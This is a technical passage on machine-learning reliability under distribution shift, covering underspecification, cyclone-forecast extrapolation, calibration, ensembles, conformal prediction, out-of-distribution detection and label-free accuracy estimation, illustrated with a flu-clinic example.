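D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was not a reliable guide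 to its score on the pixelated ones.

Pixelation is artificial, but the same thing happened with a medical model. The team trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions varied more in accuracy on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on all four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

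Chance can also affect whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Every version was right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The team then tested them on sentences about people in various occupations, in which the grammar alone settled the answer. The correlation between a version's choices and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

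In each case, the developers found the differences by retraining their own models and giving them harder tests. The standard test could not have revealed them, because the models had nearly the same score on it. But underspecification explains only part of the failures. All 50 image networks did badly on pixelated photographs, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only a few of the 56 points they lost on average.

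### Extrapolation

Models also fail when a case lies beyond the range of the training data. Two curves can agree across that range and diverge outside it, where the loss does not measure their error.

Weather forecasting is a good place to study this because it can be done in two very different ways. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. They approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, but the basic equations are the same for a breeze and a hurricane. Neural weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF.

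Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data to see whether a neural model could still forecast them. They trained one version of the model, FourCastNet, on all the data, another without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and others without those storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms, which have sustained winds above about 250 km/h.

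The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately and predicted much weaker storms. The versions trained without strong cyclones from a single ocean basin still had some skill in that basin. The model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a follow-up study of Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall, in which some of the same researchers call this kind of transfer "translocation".

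All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual test would not have shown which of them had never trained on a strong storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyclones take up only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so they have little effect on a global average.

Averages over cyclones can also hide poor forecasts of rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a neural model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

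Newer neural models are much better. Chalumeau and colleagues compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that shows the range of possible outcomes. For storms in 2025, the neural model FGN forecast the storm's position better than the ensemble in about 90% of cases, and another, GenCast, did so in 78%. Both still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based forecasts were closer to the reference data.

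This does not refute Sun and colleagues, because FGN and GenCast trained on data that included strong cyclones and so did not face the same test. Their weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and both models' wind speeds stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's operational data.

### Larger models and broader training

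Many recent models are first trained on a very large and varied collection of examples, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set for a particular task. The initial training might weaken shortcuts, because a large enough collection will include some cows on beaches.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. They fine-tuned BiT 30 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

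| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT lost 31 points of accuracy on pixelated photographs, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. This is a large improvement, but the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger network. BiT's versions still differed from each other much more on the altered images than on ordinary ones. Accuracy on blurred photographs is only an indirect measure of reliance on shortcuts. BiT is also small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

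Broad training probably helps less when the shortcut is in the fine-tuning data. DeGrave and colleagues first trained their COVID-19 network on ImageNet, but it still learned to use the letters on the X-rays. The gap between hospitals also persisted when they kept the ImageNet features fixed and fitted only a simple classifier on top. Broad training gives a network more features, but the labelled X-rays determine which of them it uses. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that network design also had little effect on the results, whereas better data had a large one.

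Standard X-ray networks still have this problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several types of network on each of four large public collections and tested each network on the other three. The best network for each collection had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 on held-out images from that collection. On the other collections, AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 in the worst cases, about as much as in the COVID-19 study five years earlier.

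## Confidence, uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A hospital that installs a network from elsewhere to read X-rays can't measure its error rate on the hospital's own patients until it has collected enough diagnoses. Until then, its doctors have to rely on error signals. An error signal is any quantity that a user can compute before learning the true outcome and that should show when a prediction is wrong. Common error signals come from the network itself or from labelled data such as its training data, so a gap in the data can weaken both the prediction and the signal.

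### Confidence and calibration

The simplest signal is the network's confidence. For each class k, the last layer of a classifier produces a score z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest p_k is the prediction, and that p_k is the confidence. The formula would make any set of scores look like probabilities, so someone has to measure whether a confidence of 0.8 really means an 80% chance of being right. If it does, and the same holds at every other level of confidence, the network is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

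$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class and P̂ is the confidence. To check it, a developer sorts n labelled test cases into M bins by confidence. In each bin B_m, the developer compares the share of correct predictions, acc, with the average confidence, conf. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

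$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were often far too confident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the 110-layer network ResNet-110 had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. This seems to be partly because, once a large network labels nearly all of its training photographs correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. During one stretch of training, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose.

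The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying the softmax. The developer chooses T to minimise the loss on held-out labelled cases. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, for example, the confidence is 98%, and T = 2 lowers it to 88%. Adjusting this one number cut the ECE of ResNet-110 to 1.26%. Temperature scaling can't correct every kind of miscalibration, and on a collection of Reuters news articles it raised an already low ECE from 0.85% to 0.91%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares later networks before and after temperature scaling, because a general tendency towards too much or too little confidence can hide other differences between them.

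Temperature scaling relies on the cases in use coming from the same distribution as the held-out cases. Even when they do, calibration doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Suppose the ground-colour rule for cows and camels gives every photograph a confidence of 90%. On the original photographs it is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones. In the country with cows on dunes, its confidence is still 90% but it is right only 70% of the time. No choice of T would help to separate the errors. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, and with two classes it doesn't change which photographs have the lowest confidence either.

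### Abstaining when confidence is low

A real network's confidence varies from case to case, so a hospital can set a threshold and send every case below it to a radiologist. If the confidence is calibrated, a threshold of 95% keeps the error rate among the remaining cases at or below 5%. The best threshold depends on the costs of errors and referrals. If a wrong diagnosis costs 50 times as much as the radiologist's time, and the radiologist is always right, the hospital should refer any case with more than a 2% chance of error.

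In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether such thresholds would still work after a distribution shift. They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortions strengthened, accuracy fell and calibration got worse under every method. Temperature scaling worked well on the original and slightly distorted photographs, but its calibration error rose considerably under stronger distortion. On heavily altered advertising data, its probabilities were worse than those of the uncorrected network.

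Ovadia and colleagues also gave the digit networks pictures from a different collection, where no digit could be the right answer. Most methods still produced confident predictions, so a confidence threshold would have let many of them through. The best method on digits, which learns a range for each weight instead of a single value, was difficult to use on larger problems. Ensembles did best on most of the other tests. When the researchers mixed ordinary newsgroup posts with text from elsewhere, ensembles also gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, which matters when setting a threshold.

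### Noise in the outcome and ignorance of the model

A model's confidence in a diagnosis can be 50% for two different reasons. The patient's scan may contain too little information for any model to make the diagnosis, or it may contain enough, but the training data were too few or too narrow for the network to learn how to use it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

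An ensemble is the standard way to estimate the two separately. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for splitting the variance of the prediction ŷ, where θ stands for the numbers that one member of the ensemble has learned:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y} \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y} \mid x, \theta)\right]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid x, \theta]\right)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

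Suppose y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and the ensemble has two networks. A network that gives a probability p of sickness implies a variance of p(1 − p). If both networks give 0.5, the noise term is 0.25 and the ignorance term is zero. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the noise term is zero and the ignorance term is 0.25. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but only the networks' disagreement in the second suggests that a better-trained model could tell whether the patient is sick.

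Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks and found that five networks gave most of the benefit. They also doubled the number of filters in a single network to test whether the ensemble did better simply because it was larger. This did not improve the single network's accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's benefit probably comes from combining different solutions.

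That fits the results on underspecification. When several solutions do equally well on a held-out test, an ensemble can sample some of them, and disagreement among its members is a useful warning. But if the training data lead every member to the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer when that shortcut fails. For example, ten networks that have learned to recognise cows by the green ground around them may all mislabel a cow on a beach in the same way.

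Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data, where they know the true relationship. On one side of the input range, the outcome follows a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. On the other side, the curve is simple and the noise is large. The ensemble's members all failed to learn the rapidly changing part in roughly the same way, so they agreed with each other there and the estimate of ignorance was low. The estimate of noise was too high, because each member treats its own systematic error as noise:

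$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here f is the true curve, f̂ is the learned one, and σ² is the true variance of the noise. If there is no noise and the prediction is off by 0.5, the estimated noise variance is about 0.25. A user would conclude that the outcome is unpredictable, when in fact the model has failed to learn the curve.

The members of an ensemble also share a single training set, so their spread omits the uncertainty that comes from training on one particular sample. To measure this uncertainty, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the simulation and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than the ordinary ensemble. Uncertainty estimates on real data and with other methods were also too low.

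Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of ignorance as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The methods can still be useful, though the paper's title calls them "fundamentally incomplete". Strong disagreement between networks is a good reason to refer a case to a doctor, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

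### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model and gives a range of values or a set of labels instead of a single answer. It guarantees how often this range or set will contain the true outcome, while calibration and ensembles give no strict guarantee.

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure. The developer takes n patients who were not in the training data and records the size of the model's error for each. These are the calibration scores. To miss no more than a share α of new patients, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position k:

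$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad C(x) = \left[f(x) - s_{(k)},\; f(x) + s_{(k)}\right]$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up, s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest score, and C(x) is the resulting range. With 99 patients and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 points, every prediction gets a range of 12 points either way. The guarantee for a new patient is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

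If the new patient is like the others, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This is true even if the model is bad, though its ranges will then be wide. The proof does assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but patients from a new hospital may not.

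The guarantee is also an average. Suppose 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to another, and the ranges contain the true value for 93% of the first group and 63% of the second. Overall coverage is then exactly as promised:

$$0.9 \times 0.93 + 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.837 + 0.063 = 0.90$$

Much worse cases are possible. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* that, with enough calibration data, coverage in a group that makes up a share π of the population can fall short of the target by up to α(1 − π)/π. With a 90% target, coverage can't fall below 80% in a group that makes up half the population, but the ranges could miss every member of a group that makes up a tenth. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unusual set could lead to ranges that miss nearly all future cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*,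 2024).

Zhong and colleagues checked whether prediction ranges for Alzheimer's disease markers, such as amyloid levels and cognitive test scores, contained the measured value equally often in different groups of patients. Ranges meant to contain it 90% of the time did so at 33 of 40 follow-up visits (82.5%) by patients with severe symptoms. The target implied 36 visits, so the gap could easily be chance. Stronger evidence comes from high-risk groups defined by genetics or severity, where the average shortfall was 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall was zero in groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although some of these groups still had shortfalls.

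An obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. If g(x) is the group to which a case belongs, the guarantee then becomes

$$\mathbb{P}\left(Y \in C(X) \mid g(X) = a\right) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every group } a$$

as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) sets out. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases in each group, since with fewer the method has to return an infinitely wide range. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest available score for such groups, which loses the guarantee. With separate calibration on this basis, coverage for the severely affected patients fell to 77.5%. It reached 90% when the researchers combined separate calibration with two other corrections, one of which enlarged the calibration sets, but the ranges had to be about twice as wide.

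*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a better method, which gives exact coverage in every group of any finite collection. This is probably the strongest positive result for any of these signals, because it holds whatever model made the predictions. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and a developer who thought to list "cows on sand" as a group would already have suspected the shortcut. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) explains that coverage for each individual input can't be guaranteed without further assumptions, so methods with that aim only approximate it while keeping the overall guarantee.

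### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that do not come from the training distribution, so that a person can check them before using the prediction. Detectors mostly use one of three scores. One is the network's confidence, with low confidence taken as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Another is the distance between the input's features and those of the training examples. If e(x) is the list of numbers in the network's second-last layer, μ_c is its average for class c, and Σ describes how these numbers vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

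$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

A density detector instead learns p(x), how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flags inputs with low values.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the AUC described earlier for X-rays, applied here to unfamiliar inputs. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one.

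Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores don't measure what users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence score measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, and a feature distance measures whether the network's representation of the input is unusual. These measures often identify inputs from a different distribution correctly, but they can be wrong.

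Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they gave it pictures of dogs, it produced almost the same features as it did for cats. Nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart, so it had discarded the information that distinguishes them. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

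Failures are easy to find in a three-class network, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To find out how well any detector could do with these networks' features, they trained an "oracle" for each set of unfamiliar images. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

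The ordinary Mahalanobis detector did much worse than the oracle. Much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. The combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

Confidence can be high on unfamiliar images and low on familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. The networks also tended to give low confidence to ordinary ImageNet photographs of several objects, because more than one label could be right. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

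Li and colleagues argue that estimates of a model's ignorance are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they shrink as training data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain possible. In a small experiment that varied only a network's last layer, more training data did make detection worse. The argument is most convincing for simple models like this one, where enough data determines every parameter. Large networks' predictions can still differ on unusual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested 50 image networks on pixelated photographs.

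Density seems the most direct approach, but by 2019 several groups, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, had found that a density model could rate images from another collection as more probable than images from its own. A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues helps to explain why a correct density is not enough. Suppose familiar inputs are spread around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector based on the true density of familiar inputs flags anything far from 0, including values such as −2 that are almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. The right comparison also depends on how unfamiliar inputs are distributed:

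$$\frac{p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{p(\text{familiar} \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

The training data provide only the denominator.

Li and colleagues accept that training on more data and more classes generally improves detection. But the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale image data, still had an oracle error of more than 5% on the hardest comparison, and the best practical detector did worse. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports better detection than established methods, using a network that can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them. One of its main tests is telling CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers. These differ much more than cats and dogs do, so the test is weak evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs that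 resemble the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. The pneumonia networks trained at a single hospital system still worked about as well in Indiana. A perfect detector would flag every X-ray from Indiana, including those the network classified correctly, and a radiologist would have to read them all.

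Conversely, the original photographs include some cows on sand, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag another one, but the ground-colour rule would label it a camel.

Trying to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make predictions worse. One common method, outlier exposure, trains a network to give every class the same probability when it is shown unrelated images. When Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the network became better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy fell by over 10% on altered images of the classes it was supposed to recognise. For those images, a user would usually prefer a correct label to a warning.

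Another option is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice. The extra class works if developers can collect examples similar to the unfamiliar inputs the network will meet. Li and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar inputs a self-driving car meets may be different every time.

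## Why errors cannot be detected without assumptions about what has changed

Confidence scores, ensembles and out-of-distribution detectors all fail under some kinds of distribution shift. Better methods may fix some of these failures, but no method can fix all of them, as a short argument shows.

1. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the true outcome in the new setting.
2. Until outcomes arrive, a developer has only the old labelled data, the model trained on them, and the new inputs.
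3. The same old data and new inputs are compatible with many different outcomes.
4. An error signal computed from them has the same value whichever of those outcomes is true, so it can't be correct for every possible shift.

This leaves open whether a signal could detect errors under the shifts that actually happen, and what a developer could do with more information than the argument assumes they have.

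### The same data with different error rates

Suppose a clinic uses a model that diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and in nobody else. In the training data, half the patients had flu. Fever occurred in 90% of patients with flu and 30% of those without it, so 60% of all patients had a fever. The model was right for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of all patients. This winter, 84% of patients have a fever, and no laboratory results are back yet.

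The model's current accuracy depends on why there are more fevers. Flu may have become more common while causing fever as often as before, which is label shift. If a share q of patients have flu, the share with a fever is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which equals 0.84 when q is 0.9. The accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

Alternatively, a nurse may have started sending home many patients without a fever before the clinic records them. This is covariate shift, because a patient with a given temperature is as likely to have flu as before. In the training data, 75% of patients with a fever had flu and 87.5% of those without a fever did not. The accuracy is now 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

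Or another virus may be going round. Suppose half the patients still have flu, and 90% of those still have a fever, but so do 78% of the patients without flu. Fever is now a weaker sign of flu, which is concept shift. The accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 56%.

| | Patients with a fever | Accuracy | Chance of flu with a fever | Chance of flu without a fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 80% | 75% | 12.5% |
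| More flu | 84% | 88% | 96% | 56% |
| Fewer patients without a fever | 84% | 77% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Another virus | 84% | 56% | 54% | 31% |

The clinic's unlabelled records are identical in the last three rows. If what a fever indicates could change without limit, these records would be consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

The clinic can't tell which patients to double-check either. If there is more flu, the model is wrong about 56% of patients without a fever and only 4% of those with one, so a doctor should re-examine the patients without a fever. If the nurse is sending people home, the model is wrong about 12.5% of patients without a fever and 25% of those with one, so the doctor should re-examine the patients with a fever. No signal can rank the two groups correctly by error rate in both cases.

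An out-of-distribution detector could show that fevers had become more common, but not whether the model had become more or less accurate. Accuracy can also change with no visible sign. If fever became equally common in both groups, at 60%, the records would look just like the training data, but the model would be right only half the time.

### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the developer knows exactly both the old distribution of inputs and outcomes, p_s(x, y), and the new distribution of inputs, p_t(x), so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

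By their Proposition 1, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable, meaning uniquely determined by the available data and stated assumptions, if and only if those data and assumptions determine a single p_t(y given x), the chance of each outcome given the input in the new setting.

One direction of the proof is easy, because anyone who knows how often each outcome follows each input can calculate how often a classifier is wrong. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates for these frequencies, p and p′, both fit everything the developer has but differ for some inputs. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p gives outcome 1 a higher chance than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower chance. For each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′, so its overall error rate is higher under p. The developer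 cannot tell from the data which candidate is true.

It follows directly (Corollary 1) that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. This holds even if the developer knows that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift, but not which.

The proof needs only one classifier whose error rate differs between the candidates, and some classifiers may have the same error rate under both. Garg and colleagues go too far in claiming, for an example with two overlapping bell curves, that every classifier's error rate differs between label shift and covariate shift. One term in their derivation also has the wrong sign, but neither problem affects the corollary. The clinic's model has a higher error rate under covariate shift (23%) than under label shift (12%), while a model that never diagnosed flu would have a lower one (65%,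 compared with 90%). Choosing between these two models at random, in the right proportion, would therefore give the same error rate under both shifts.

Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. For example, a clinic that knew the only change was an increase in flu could estimate the model's accuracy at 88%, but it could also diagnose flu in everyone and be right 90% of the time.

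### When the type of shift is known

A known type of shift can be enough to calculate the new error rate. The developer goes back to the old labelled cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Under covariate shift the weights depend on the inputs, and under label shift they depend on the outcomes:

$$\text{error}_{\text{covariate}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\right], \qquad \text{error}_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\right]$$

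The symbol 𝟙 is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the average is over the old data.

In the clinic's training data, 15% of patients had a fever without flu and 5% had flu without a fever. Under covariate shift, patients with a fever get a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 and the others get 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. The new error rate is 15% × 1.4 + 5% × 0.4 = 23%. Under label shift, patients with flu get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new error rate is then 15% × 0.2 + 5% × 1.8 = 12%.

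Each calculation is correct if its assumption holds, but *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that identifying the type of shift from unlabelled data is generally difficult or impossible. Its own method doesn't assume a type, but it needs two unlabelled samples from the new setting and assumes that they differ only in their share of positive cases. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y given x) has stayed the same. Methods for label shift, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), instead assume that P(x given y) has stayed the same.

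Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. However common flu becomes, label shift can't raise the share of patients with a fever above 90% or lower it below 30%, so a share of 95% would mean that something else had changed. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because any mix of the kinds of input that occurred in training is compatible with an unchanged P(y given x).

### Estimates based on confidence

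Real shifts may be much less varied than those the proof allows. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that if shifts were as bad as possible, networks would have exactly 0% accuracy, which hardly ever happens. Several groups have therefore looked for regularities that hold across many real shifts.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), is one of the simplest ways to estimate a network's error rate in a new setting. If the network gets 20% of held-out cases wrong, the developer finds the confidence threshold that 20% of all held-out cases fall below. The estimated error rate is the share of new cases below that threshold, so if 35% of them fall below it, the estimate is 35%.

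Tests of ATC on image and text collections measured how far its estimates were from the true accuracy. After temperature scaling, the average gap was 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts from ImageNet and 4.9 for artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The gap was larger, from 6.6 to 18.3 points, on four collections where the new photographs showed subtypes of a class that were missing from training, such as new breeds of dog under the label "dog". Using the network's average confidence as the estimate was worse still, with gaps of 22 to 30 points.

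ATC can work even when a model uses a shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simplified classifier that combines a reliable feature with a shortcut. In the cow and camel example, the classifier uses both shape and ground colour, and makes mistakes only when shape and ground colour conflict. The cases below the threshold are also all ones with this conflict. If such cases become more common, the numbers of errors and cases below the threshold rise in proportion, so the estimate stays correct. But if the animals' shapes also become less distinct, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

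Even an estimate that is exactly right doesn't show which predictions are wrong, because it only requires the number of errors above the threshold to equal the number of correct predictions below it. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, showed that the estimate depends only on how the confidence score ranks the cases. With two classes, nearly all common scores give the same ranking, so switching between them or applying temperature scaling would not improve a bad estimate.

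### Agreement between networks

Another regularity appears when researchers plot many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the old data. With both axes on a suitable scale, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer could use this line to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data, but would need labelled new data to draw it.

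Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines were nearly the same:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + b$$

Here "old" and "new" mean either one network's accuracy on the two datasets or a pair's agreement on them, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A developer can find a and b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy. On satellite images from later years, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. For a network with an old accuracy of 80%, this line predicts a new accuracy of 75%, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 74%.

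The method also includes a check that needs no labels. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy probably doesn't either. This happened with images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, where a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. When both did follow a line, the method's accuracy predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. Baek and colleagues tested more than 20 shifts, but they did not prove that the pattern must hold for other shifts, and it did not hold for other kinds of model such as random forests.

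### Bounds from a critic

A developer may care more about an upper limit on the error rate than about the best single estimate. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, ATC underestimated the error rate in 70% of cases. Many underestimates are expected, since even an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, but a hospital could not rely on such an estimate as a worst case.

Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic represents a possible set of true labels under which the model would do badly. They assume that the real labels are no worse for the model than the critic's, which gives, apart from a correction for sample size,

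$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \text{old error} + (\text{disagreement on new inputs} - \text{disagreement on old inputs})$$

For the clinic, the best critic is a rule that never diagnoses flu. It disagrees with the model about everyone with a fever, who make up 60% of the old patients and 84% of the new ones. The bound is therefore 20% + 24% = 44%. The error rates under the three explanations of the extra fevers are 12%, 23% and 44%, so none exceeds the bound. But the bound would fail if, for example, fever became a sign that a patient did not have flu.

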